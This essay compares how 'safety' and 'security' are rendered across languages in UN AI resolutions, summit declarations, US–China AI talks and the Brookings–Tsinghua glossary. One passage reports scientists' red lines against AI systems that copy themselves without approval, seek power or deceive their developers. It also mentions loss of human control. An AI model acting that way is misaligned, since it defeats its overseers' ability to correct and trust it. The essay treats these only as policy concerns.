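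The rule of equally authentic versions applies to the Act but not to the Code, which is not legislation. Before the 2026 amendments, the Commission could have approved the Code through a binding act and made it valid throughout the EU. The European Union removed that power, explaining that such codes have "limited legal effect". The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, and providers can rely on a code that passes. A French or German title for a chapter of the Code therefore has no legal authority of its own. The Commission's digital policy website also offers automatic translations of its pages, so a title there may be machine-translated. In a dispute over what a company had promised, the English text it signed would presumably be the best evidence.

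The chapter's wording matters more than its title. The fifth commitment covers "safety mitigations", such as filtering training data or making the model refuse dangerous requests. The sixth covers "security mitigations", which protect the model from theft by outsiders and employees. If a French translator wrote sécurité for both, or a German one wrote Sicherheit, the two commitments would have the same heading. A company's lawyer might then assign both to the cybersecurity team, which could protect the model's files well but never test whether the model helps someone make a weapon. Article 55 of the Act offers a partial solution because it already uses cybersécurité and Cybersicherheit for protecting the model. Translators could use those words for the sixth commitment and keep sécurité and Sicherheit for the fifth.

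## Checking translations of UN resolutions and summit declarations

EU law exists in 24 language versions of equal force, and a court can reconcile them. The United Nations has six official languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish), but General Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI are recommendations, and no court resolves differences between their versions. Summit declarations have no fixed set of languages. Someone who notices a discrepancy in one of these texts first has to find out which version the governments negotiated and who produced the others.

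### Who translated resolution 78/265

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI that was led by the United States and backed by more than 120 other countries, according to Mishra's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). The draft, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (UN General Assembly, 2024), lists 55 sponsors and is marked "Original: English". China is not among the 55, but the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country formally opposed it.

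UN Secretariat translators, not governments, produce the other official versions. The Chinese and French drafts carry the dates 15 and 18 March at the foot, which suggests that the translations were ready before the Assembly met on 21 March and that delegates could have read the title in their own language before agreeing to it. A delegation that dislikes a translation can ask the Secretariat to correct it.

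There is also a German version, the UN General Assembly's *Nutzung der Möglichkeiten sicherer und vertrauenswürdiger Systeme der künstlichen Intelligenz* (2024). German is not an official UN language, and the UN's German translation section depends on money from German-speaking countries. The General Assembly's library record lists this version under "Other". UN staff translated it carefully, but if it differed from the English, a lawyer would have little reason to prefer it.

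### Where the three adjectives came from

The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" appeared in US policy before it appeared in international documents. In July 2023 the White House used it for voluntary commitments by seven AI companies, and grouped the commitments under safety, security and trust. Safety covered testing models before release. Security covered protecting a model's weights from hackers and insiders, and encouraging outsiders to report vulnerabilities. Trust covered watermarks, public reports on what a model can and cannot do, and research on harm to society. President Biden put the same three adjectives in the title of his executive order on AI that October, and the G7 used them in the Hiroshima AI Process.

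The UN resolution includes many of these measures. In it, the General Assembly encourages governments to let outsiders report technical vulnerabilities, to support watermarking, and to invest in safeguards that include "physical security" and "artificial intelligence systems security". In its code of conduct for AI developers, the G7 had asked for physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insider threats. "Artificial intelligence systems security" therefore probably means protection against attackers.

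However, the Assembly defined the whole phrase at once instead of keeping the American distinction between "safe" and "secure". Its definition covers civilian AI systems that are "human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive" and respectful of human rights and privacy, among other qualities. None of these qualities is resistance to attack, though protecting privacy comes close. The next paragraph of the preamble mentions both accidents and "malicious actors", but doesn't assign one to "safe" and the other to "secure". According to Mishra, the American ambassador spoke of "safety and security" as a pair when she presented the text, so the United States, its main sponsor, still seems to have had two ideas in mind.

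The phrase is hard to translate because the definition treats its three adjectives as a single label, so a translator cannot look up what "secure" adds to "safe". For languages with one word for both, the UN's translators have variously left one adjective out, used a rough substitute, or described what "secure" means.

### The title in six languages

The table gives the phrase from the title. The last column shows how each version translates "reliable" in the definition, because its translation overlaps with the title in several languages. The French is from the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* (2024). The English is also from the draft, but the adopted English title has the same wording.

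| Language | Phrase in the title | Literal back-translation | "Reliable" in the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | safe, secure and trustworthy | (original) | reliable |
| French | sûrs, sécurisés et dignes de confiance | safe, secured and worthy of trust | fiables |
| Spanish | seguros y fiables | safe or secure, and reliable | fiables |
| Russian | безопасных, защищенных и надежных | safe or secure, protected and reliable | надежными |
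| Arabic | المأمونة والمؤمَّنة والموثوقة | safe, secured and trusted | موثوقة |
| Chinese | 安全、可靠和值得信赖 | safe or secure, reliable and worthy of trust | 可靠 |

Russian has the same problem as German, since bezopasnost (безопасность) covers both safety and security. The Russian translators solved it by adding zashchishchennyi (защищенный), "protected". The Arabic version uses two adjectives from the same root, one meaning "safe" and the other "made secure". French does much the same with sécurisé, which people also use of websites and payments. An aviation regulator, for whom the noun sécurité means safety, would probably still understand systèmes sécurisés as systems protected against intruders.

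The Spanish title of the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial*, has two adjectives where the English has three, because *seguro* covers both "safe" and "secure". The German also has two, *sicher* and *vertrauenswürdig*. Neither translation is wrong, but a reader who has only the Spanish or German cannot tell that the Americans had proposed three qualities.

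English writers can also drop the second adjective, "secure". In a summary of a later resolution, the American Society of International Law (ASIL) refers to the American text "on safe and trustworthy AI systems". A note in the society's journal, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), has all three adjectives in its full title. This omission by English-speaking lawyers is a good reason not to look for a political motive if "secure" is missing from a back-translation of the Spanish.

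### "Secure" and "reliable" in Chinese

In the adopted Chinese version, the second adjective is kekao (可靠), "reliable". The translators also used kekao for "reliable" in the definition and in "reliable content authentication", and the related noun for "reliability". They used anquan both for "security" in the passage on safeguards and for "safety" in "online safety".

The Chinese title has no separate word for "secure", but anquan already includes that meaning. The translation loses the distinction between safety and security and adds reliability. The translators may have reasoned that anquan covered the first two English adjectives and that a list of three needed another word. They may also have been influenced by a familiar phrase, since Chinese leaders have long said that AI should be anquan, reliable and controllable. No translator's note explains the choice. A word for "protected", as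 in the Russian translation, would have been closer to the English.

The Chinese is slightly circular because kekao ("reliable") also appears in the definition. It describes anquan, reliable and trustworthy systems that must be human-centred, reliable, explainable and so on. The Spanish, Russian and Arabic versions have the same flaw because their word for "trustworthy" also means "reliable". Of the official languages, only English and French keep "reliable" out of the title. The Chinese title is therefore unusual in where it puts reliability, but not in including it.

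The Chinese text also adds "must" (必须). This turns a clumsy definition in the English, where the systems "are such that they are" human-centric and reliable, into a requirement.

A Chinese reader is unlikely to conclude from the title that protection against hackers doesn't matter. More plausibly, an English reader who back-translated the title as "safe, reliable and trustworthy" could think that Beijing had removed "secure" from a UN text. But UN staff chose the Chinese wording, and anquan still covers security. No identifiable reader appears to have made this mistake, so under the grades used here it is a possible misreading.

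There is no sign that any government objected to kekao. The Chinese draft of 11 March already used it, and the UN kept it in the version it issued in April. The lack of objections is weak evidence that China was satisfied with the wording, because its diplomats may have worked from the English.

### Larger differences in the body of the resolution

The versions differ more in the second numbered paragraph than in the title. The English version "stresses the need for the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems to promote, not hinder, digital transformation. The sentence is awkward, and the translators understood it in three ways.

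| Versions | What the Assembly stresses |
|---|---|
| Arabic, German | The standard for such systems should promote digital transformation, not hinder it |
| Chinese, French draft | It is necessary to set standards for such systems, in order to promote digital transformation, not hinder it |
| Spanish, Russian | Such systems are needed, to promote digital transformation and not hinder it |

The Arabic and German versions follow the English grammar most closely. They put a limit on standards, which a company could quote against strict rules. The Chinese and French versions turn the sentence into a call for standards, which a regulator could quote in favour of new ones. The Spanish and Russian versions leave out the standard. These differences matter more than whether "secure" has its own adjective, because they change what the Assembly is asking governments to do. But the resolution is not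 binding, and apparently no government has relied on one version against another.

The translators also disagreed about the word "compound" in the English statement that the misuse of AI could "increase the potential risk for accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". It can be a verb, meaning that AI makes existing threats worse, or an adjective describing the threats. The French and Arabic translators read it as a verb. The Chinese, Spanish, Russian and German translators read it as an adjective, and wrote of multiple, complex or mutually reinforcing threats. All of them kept accidents separate from malicious actors, so this passage preserves the difference between safety and security better than the title does.

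The word bezopasnost appears more often in the Russian version than "safety" and "security" combined do in the English. The translators usually rendered "safeguards" as mery bezopasnosti (меры безопасности), literally "safety measures" or "security measures". This suits the passage on physical security, but they also used it for safeguards for copyright and for human rights. A researcher who counted bezopasnost in the Russian text would overestimate how much of the resolution is about security. Someone translating the Russian back into English could produce "security measures to respect intellectual property rights".

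The German version of the UN General Assembly text has a similar addition. It uses Sicherheitsvorfälle, which can mean "safety incidents" or "security incidents", where the English mentions reports of "artificial intelligence incidents". In computing, a Sicherheitsvorfall is usually a breach, so a German reader might leave out a biased decision or a wrong diagnosis that the English would include. The German also uses Datensicherung, the everyday word for a backup, for "securing data".

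The UN General Assembly's French draft instead omits "vulnerabilities" where the English calls for the testing and mitigation of "vulnerabilities and risks" before AI systems go into use. "Vulnerabilities" is more closely associated with security than "risks" is, but the loss is small because the next item in the French says users and third parties should be able to report technical vulnerabilities.

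None of these differences appears to have prompted a public complaint or a policy change, but they could still cause misreadings. The one about standards would be the most useful to check before quoting the resolution in another language.

### The China-led resolution

China introduced resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted in July 2024, again without a vote. Its title, "Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence", omits the adjectives "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they remain in the text at least where it cites the March resolution by name.

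ASIL summarises the Chinese resolution's aim as bridging the "AI divide" through shared knowledge, funding and help with building capacity, with attention to ethics and human rights. Like the American resolution of March, it leaves out military uses. It also calls for a fair business environment, and the American text has a similar provision. The absence of "safe, secure and trustworthy" from the new title need not be a Chinese rejection of the phrase, since a resolution about helping poorer countries to develop AI would not need it there. The American text was also largely about development. It refers to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals throughout, even though the American representative introduced it with a remark about AI's "existential challenges", according to the United Nations meeting record.

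The United States did not treat the change of title as a defeat either. Its mission to the UN told the Associated Press that the Chinese resolution furthered the approach Washington had set out in March.

### Four summits and their titles

The declarations from the international AI summits are not UN documents, and the UN does not routinely translate them. English was the common text at each summit.

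| Summit | English title of the main text | Wording on safety or security |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The Bletchley Declaration | AI should be "safe", human-centric, trustworthy and responsible |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI | "Safe" comes first of three aims |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" appears in a list of priorities |
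| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | One of seven themes is "Secure and Trusted AI" |

France published the Paris statement in French as well as English, and South Korea issued the Seoul Declaration in Korean. A host's own version deserves more weight than a newspaper's because officials who took part in the negotiations could check it. However, it is not an authentic version in the sense of EU law, and other participants did not necessarily review it. The English text is the one to rely on for Bletchley and New Delhi. Versions from other participants' ministries are translations for information, and Japanese ministries often mark theirs 仮訳 (kariyaku, "provisional translation"). Press versions may cover only part of a declaration or follow a news agency's house style.

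The names of the summits moved from "Safety" to a city, then to "Action" and "Impact". The hosts announced the names in English, so translation did not cause this change. The change is also clear in translation, since a reader who knew the Bletchley meeting as 人工智能安全峰会 ("AI anquan summit") could easily see that the later names lacked anquan.

A change from "safe" to "secure" is much harder to see in translation. The Indian hosts had called the relevant working group "Safe and Trusted AI", but the declaration uses "Secure and Trusted AI". Both adjectives would normally be translated as anquan in Chinese, sicher in German and seguro in Spanish. English-speaking commentators can argue about whether the hosts meant to shift the focus from accidents to attackers, but many of their foreign colleagues would not know from a translation that the wording had changed. Korean readers could see the change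 only if the translator switched from anjeon to boan. No participating government seems to have complained about the change.

The Bletchley Declaration uses "safety" in the same broad sense as the British paper written for that summit, since the signatories, including China, were worried about both intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. China did not join the Seoul Declaration, but there is no evidence that the word "safe" was the reason. Only ten countries and the EU adopted that declaration, at a leaders' session with fewer participants.

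### Why Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris

About 60 countries, including China, France and India, endorsed the Paris statement on 11 February 2025, but Britain and the United States did not. Both had taken part in the earlier summits, and the Paris text contains the phrase that the United States had promoted at the UN eleven months before, which raises the question of whether they disagreed about its meaning.

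The British government's explanation was that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security. The first complaint is fair, since the statement lists broad priorities and assigns few tasks. The second relates to the word "secure". The statement calls for AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy. Here "secure" describes a quality of the AI system. It does not commit anyone to protecting a state against hostile uses of AI, and the statement has no substantial passage on that subject. British officials seem to have read the word correctly and wanted more on national security. Three days later the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

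The United States did not publish a clause-by-clause explanation of its objections, so the best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on the same day. He said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He also warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The statement contains little regulation, and "safe" is only one of its many adjectives. His objections fit the statement's general emphasis on international governance, inclusion and sustainability better than any phrase about safety.

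The change of government explains the American position at the Paris summit better than the wording does. Vance disliked the "AI safety" agenda but did not misread the term. The Biden administration had written "safe, secure and trustworthy" into American policy, and President Trump revoked the executive order of that name on his first day back in office, three weeks before the summit.

Translation can be ruled out with some confidence as a cause of the British and American refusal. Officials from both countries had the English text, and neither government cited the French. Both governments would probably have refused an equally clear text in any language, although their refusal is sometimes mentioned as evidence that countries mean different things by "safety".

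A year later both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Its passage on secure and trusted AI favours voluntary, industry-led measures, which is closer to what Vance had asked for. That passage's heading also has "secure" where the Paris list had "safe, secure and trustworthy", but the two texts differ in so many other ways that nobody can tell from the signatures whether the change of word mattered.

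## Terms used in US–China talks on AI risk

The governments at the Paris summit argued over one English text, but after US–China talks on AI, each government usually publishes its own readout in its own language. If the American readout contains "safety" and the Chinese one doesn't contain anquan, a translator may be responsible, or the two governments may have chosen to report different things.

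### What each government named as the subject

The official talks date from 15 November 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and endorsed a dialogue on AI. The White House reported that the leaders had affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI and "improve AI safety" through government talks. The Chinese readout listed only 建立人工智能政府间对话 ("establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI") among the results. The word anquan does not appear in that item, so the difference did not come from translation.

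The table compares this meeting with later ones. Where a government published little, it uses what officials told journalists.

| Meeting | Subject according to American officials | Subject according to Chinese officials | "Safety" or anquan |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Risks of advanced AI, and improving AI safety | A dialogue on AI | "Safety" on the American side only |
| Geneva, May 2024 | AI safety and risk management; misuse of AI, including by China | Technological risks, global governance and other concerns | "Safety" as an American subject; anquan as a quality that AI should have |
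| Beijing, May 2026 | Guardrails, and keeping powerful models from non-state actors | Development and governance of AI | Neither as the stated subject |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Neither in the name or stated subject |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Preventing AI anquan risks, and human control of AI | Anquan on the Chinese side |

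In Geneva, Chinese officials used anquan in a phrase about making AI 有益、安全、公平 ("beneficial, safe and fair"). "Safe" is the natural translation because anquan here describes the technology. The two sides differed more over substance than over wording. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions such as export controls on chips. The Chinese also wanted the UN to play the central role in AI governance, a position the Americans did not endorse.

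The May 2026 announcement was shorter. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that Xi and President Trump had agreed to start a dialogue between governments. The White House had not yet formally announced it, but Trump spoke of possible "guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Geopolitechs also quotes Bessent as mentioning "the highest level of safety", but he was talking about American companies.

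By September both governments were describing the subject as risks and benefits. "Risk" translates easily into Chinese as fengxian (风险), and both words cover accidents as well as attacks. Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the state news agency's account of the White House meeting, does not use anquan in its passage on AI. Xi instead spoke of preventing the misuse and malicious use of AI, and said that humans should keep control of the technology. Using "risk" avoided a translation problem, though nothing suggests that the negotiators chose the word for that reason.

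Commentators soon reintroduced the term anquan, which the agreed wording omits. A commentary on China Economic Net, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), repeats the agreed wording about risks and benefits, then describes the new arrangement as a way to manage anquan fengxian (安全风险). Its examples of risk include false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious misuse. "Security risks" would be a poor translation for that list, and however the phrase is translated, it would be wrong to quote it as the subject the governments had agreed on.

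### "Super intelligence" for AI

The more obvious difference in September was over the name of the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), Trump and Xi had agreed to call AI super intelligence. Chinese sources kept using the ordinary word for AI, rengong zhineng (人工智能). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) uses it in the name of the dialogue, and four days after the White House meeting Guo still spoke of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's Japanese service.

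In Xinhua's September account, Trump calls AI rengong zhineng. In its later report on the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and chaoji zhineng (超级智能), "super intelligence". Xi still says rengong zhineng in the same article. Xinhua was apparently willing to use Trump's term when reporting his remarks, without adopting it more generally.

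Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people in almost every field, and the Chinese term chaoji zhineng has the same technical meaning. The Trump administration uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* mixes the two senses. It explains "SI" as another name for AI, then quotes an essay by Meta's Alexandr Wang on whether people could control superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. A Chinese reader of the Shenzhen readout could reasonably think Trump was proposing joint work on superhuman machines, and an English reader could think the dialogue excluded today's chatbots. Either reader would misunderstand the scope of the whole dialogue, so a translator should explain the term at its first use.

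### The Shenzhen remarks

In Shenzhen, Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination, prevent AI anquan risks and keep AI under human control (防范人工智能安全风险，确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's English version, which has "security risks". The headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) has "safety". It may refer to something else Xi said that week, since he was also hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit.

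"Safety and security risks" would translate Xi's sentence better than either word alone. The clause about human control suggests that safety is meant, because a system can escape control without any attacker. In September Xi also asked for joint action against malicious use, which is a security matter by most definitions. Someone quoting Xinhua's English should keep "security" but mention the clause that follows, since "security risks" alone suggests hackers or rivalry between states.

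Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and Xi had agreed at the same meeting that it would be good to have at least something in place on AI. Some readers have seen his account only in translation. 張's Chinese-language article *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事* calls these measures xianzhi (限制), "restrictions". HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ: Μιλήσαμε με τον Σι για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* calls them δικλίδες ασφαλείας, literally "safety valves". Trump's word was presumably "guardrails", which he had used in May. The Chinese term sounds more like legal limits, and the Greek more like engineering.

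In both translations, Trump was asked what "minimum" meant and replied that they had not gone into definitions, so a translator cannot learn from the meeting which measures he meant. The Taiwanese United Daily News article *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* adds that he told Fox News both leaders wanted to regulate AI for reasons of *anquan*. In English, he could have said "safety", "security" or both.

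Bessent described a narrower agreement. After the trip, he told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). According to VOA, neither government included this in a written statement after the talks. Xi's sentence in the Chinese readout covers all AI but doesn't specify any decision that a person must make. The two accounts are compatible, but Xi's sentence is not a translation of Bessent's statement and does not confirm it.

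It is also unclear when the new dialogue first met. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September, before the presidents met (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* counts this as the first AI dialogue, chaired by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, and gives 27 November as the date of the next. But on 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be, and the spokesperson referred the question to the department responsible (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026)). Because 首次会议 ("first meeting") could also mean the 2024 meeting in Geneva, a translator needs to check the year.

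There seems to be no public account of a session on 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, said that the dialogue's status was unclear and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at APEC.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

Experts from the two countries have worked on definitions more systematically than their governments have. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a Track II dialogue (unofficial talks between experts, often including former officials). By June 2026, they had held 14 rounds and each side had released three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence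 in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

The teams wanted a glossary so that each could understand exactly what the other meant. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that they compared definitions published by their own governments' agencies rather than seek a "lowest common denominator" that both could agree on. A compromise definition might have pleased both teams without matching either country's official usage. With the official definitions side by side, a negotiator can see where the same term covers different things.

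They discussed the first six terms at their ninth meeting, in Munich on 18 February 2024:

1. weapons systems
2. unmanned systems
3. autonomy and automation
4. autonomous weapons systems
5. lethality
6. human-machine interaction

All six suit a dialogue about military AI. Safety and security are not among them.

The Chinese definitions appeared in August 2024 as Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*. They come from sources such as military dictionaries, national standards and a Chinese working paper for the UN. Some entries are useful because they note that there is no exact match, where a bilingual dictionary would probably give only a literal Chinese equivalent. Under "chain of command", the Chinese team gives "command relationship" as the most similar term. The team also explains that "meaningful human control" is not an official military term but a concept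 from scholars' papers, then gives its own understanding of it.

"Autonomous weapon system" shows what the method can reveal. The US Defense Department defines it as a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The Chinese glossary instead divides such weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To be unacceptable, a system should have at least five features:

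- it is lethal
- no human can intervene during the whole mission
- nobody can stop it after activation
- it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- it learns and extends its functions beyond what people expected

An armed drone that picks its own targets meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon even if its operator can recall it. China would not class a drone that can be recalled as unacceptable, because it lacks at least one of the features in the Chinese definition. If both governments promised to ban "unacceptable autonomous weapons", the Americans might expect the ban to cover more weapons than the Chinese did, even if the translation were perfect.

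The glossary has no heading for safety or security among its first 25 entries, although both words occur in the definitions. Two entries give China's 2022 position on the same class of autonomous weapons. In one, acceptable weapons must be "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably used". In the other, the aim is to ensure that weapons are "secure, reliable, manageable". The Chinese word is almost certainly anquan in both, but the first entry cites the Chinese text of the working paper and the second cites its English version, so two translators probably made different choices. The inconsistency is awkward in a document meant to clarify terms, because an American reader could take "safely" to be about malfunctions and "secure" to be about hacking, though nobody appears to have done so.

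Tsinghua CISS also defines the reliability of AI systems to include some resistance to malicious attacks and a fallback for severe problems. Under this definition, "reliable" is a slightly better substitute for "secure" in the Chinese title of the 2024 UN resolution than it first seemed. But the definition does not explain the UN translators' choice, because it came later and they had no reason to follow a think tank's usage.

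The teams moved on to AI risk at their twelfth round, in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025. They proposed 20 terms related to risk, and each side then defined nine of them. The summary of Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes the purpose as better mutual understanding of "potential security risks" but lists none of the terms, so it is unclear whether "safety" or "security" was among the nine. The phrase "security risks" does not prove that "security" was, because it describes the subject of the exercise.

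The partners also describe their dialogue differently, Brookings as being about AI in national security and Tsinghua as being about AI and international security. "National security" emphasizes how each state uses AI and protects itself against it, while "international security" emphasizes relations between states. The Chinese wording also avoids the political sense of guojia anquan (national security), but Tsinghua may have chosen it simply because "International Security" is already in its centre's name.

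Within that dialogue, Xiao Qian of CISS writes in English about cooperation on "AI safety" and warns against the "excessive securitisation" of technology. Similarly, aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warning that "AI security" should not become an all-purpose justification for restricting civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange. These English texts use "safety" when discussing cooperation and "security" when discussing rivalry, a distinction that *anquan* alone would not make in Chinese.

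### Scientists who name the dangers

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading Chinese and Western scientists, uses anquan for "safety" in its Chinese name. Participants avoid much of the difficulty by saying what might go wrong. Their Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed red lines for AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks autonomously, or deceive their developers.

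This list includes both safety and security items by any of the definitions used so far. A translator can render every item without deciding which kind it is, because phrases like "copy itself" and "cyberattack" have clear equivalents in Chinese. The scientists' Venice statement, six months later, warned of both loss of human control and malicious use. Readers of either language can see that only malicious use requires an attacker, whether the title says "safety" or "security".

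Scientists can name dangers more easily than governments can. The scientists did not have to decide whether American export controls were on the agenda, or whether China's own uses of AI counted as misuse. Their statements show that Chinese and English can express the same concerns precisely, but not that officials would have agreed if they had used the same wording.

### Vocabulary and the official talks

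Experts on both sides want more work on terms. Brookings considered the glossary necessary for a precise understanding, and Xiao recommends "dialogue on terminology and risk frameworks" as one practical step. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying in November that the new dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But none of these remarks amounts to a claim that unclear terms held back the talks in 2024.

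Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings dialogue and once handled China policy at the White House, blames poor preparation for the problems with the Biden administration's only attempt at official AI talks. In *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman 2026), he calls the attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda and of what they would achieve. He recommends diplomatic groundwork to align these expectations before the next meeting. He does not mention terminology here, although he has spent years in a dialogue that produced a glossary.

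The delegations in Geneva fit his explanation. Geopolitechs reports that the foreign ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, supported by the technology and internet regulators, and that China treated the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and sent officials who specialised in AI and critical technologies. Diplomats trying to calm relations could disappoint specialists who came to discuss dangerous models, and be disappointed by them, even if every term were translated accurately.

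Vocabulary might still have contributed to the mismatch. The Chinese governance framework of September 2024 lists foreign export restrictions among AI's anquan risks. If Chinese officials already thought this way that May, they could have taken an American invitation to discuss "AI safety" to include chips. The Americans would have seen chips as a trade or national security matter and thought the Chinese were changing the subject. This explanation is coherent, but there is no evidence that any delegate understood the invitation this way, and China had an obvious reason to complain about chip controls whatever the meeting was called.

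The timing suggests that vocabulary was not the main obstacle to agreement. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Track II teams exchanged their risk terms only in February 2025. The leaders succeeded partly because "nuclear weapons" and "human control" are concrete and easy to translate. Both governments also had a strong interest in that outcome, and experts in the Track II dialogue had already reached a similar understanding.

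Official talks on AI then lapsed until 2026. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about a wider dialogue during this period and more concerned with chips and computing power. When talks resumed, the two governments agreed on terms no more than before, and Washington was soon using a different name for AI itself, but the threat had changed. Bessent pointed to a jump in the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model and wanted to keep such systems away from non-state actors. Chinese experts also worried about non-state actors getting them. Differing interests and poor preparation therefore explain the stalled talks better than the words "safety" and anquan do. A misreading of those words in Geneva is only a possibility.

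Definitions may matter more for the incident channel that the presidents agreed to in September. The Chinese wording uses shijian (事件), a neutral word for an event or incident. United Daily News says the channel is for zhongda tufa shijian (重大突發事件), "major emergencies", which sets a higher threshold. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, wants the two sides to align their definitions of AI accidents and decide which incidents they must report, according to The Free Press Journal. If "accident" excludes attacks, as it usually does in English, a government could decide that the channel doesn't cover an AI-assisted intrusion into a power grid.

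An official who calls the other country about an AI incident may not know whether it was an attack. Xiao warns that a malfunctioning AI system could look like a hostile act by the other country, and that telling the two apart may become harder as systems grow more autonomous. A channel limited to either safety or security incidents would require officials to classify an event before they had the facts, though they would be calling partly to find out which it was.

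## How other countries understood the 2025 renaming of AI institutes

Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes in 2025, but only Britain replaced it with "security". In February the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. In June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In languages that use one word for safety and security, such as Chinese, the British institute's old and new names have the same literal translation. A Chinese reader could think that Britain had kept its commitment to AI safety while the United States had abandoned it.

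### What Britain changed

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February, three days after his government refused to sign the Paris summit statement. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflects a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also gained a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory and a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office.

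Most of these risks involve someone using a normally functioning AI to hurt other people. Kyle used "security" to mean protection of the public. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, published the same month, reported that the specialists consulted all agreed that AI security means protecting models from threats such as hacking, data breaches and poisoning. By that definition, research on whether a chatbot can help someone make a biological weapon is not AI security.

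The government also announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that his department was dealing with those matters in other ways, including a Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance. Yet he had promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the same release that it had focused on security from the start. Kyle's statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, also referred to priorities that the team had "always focused on".

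These assurances are consistent only if the institute had done little work on bias. The government used the future tense in the press release, which suggests that something was about to stop. But in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle used the present tense, saying that the institute's scientists "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". He did not explain in the speech or the letter whether they had ever studied bias.

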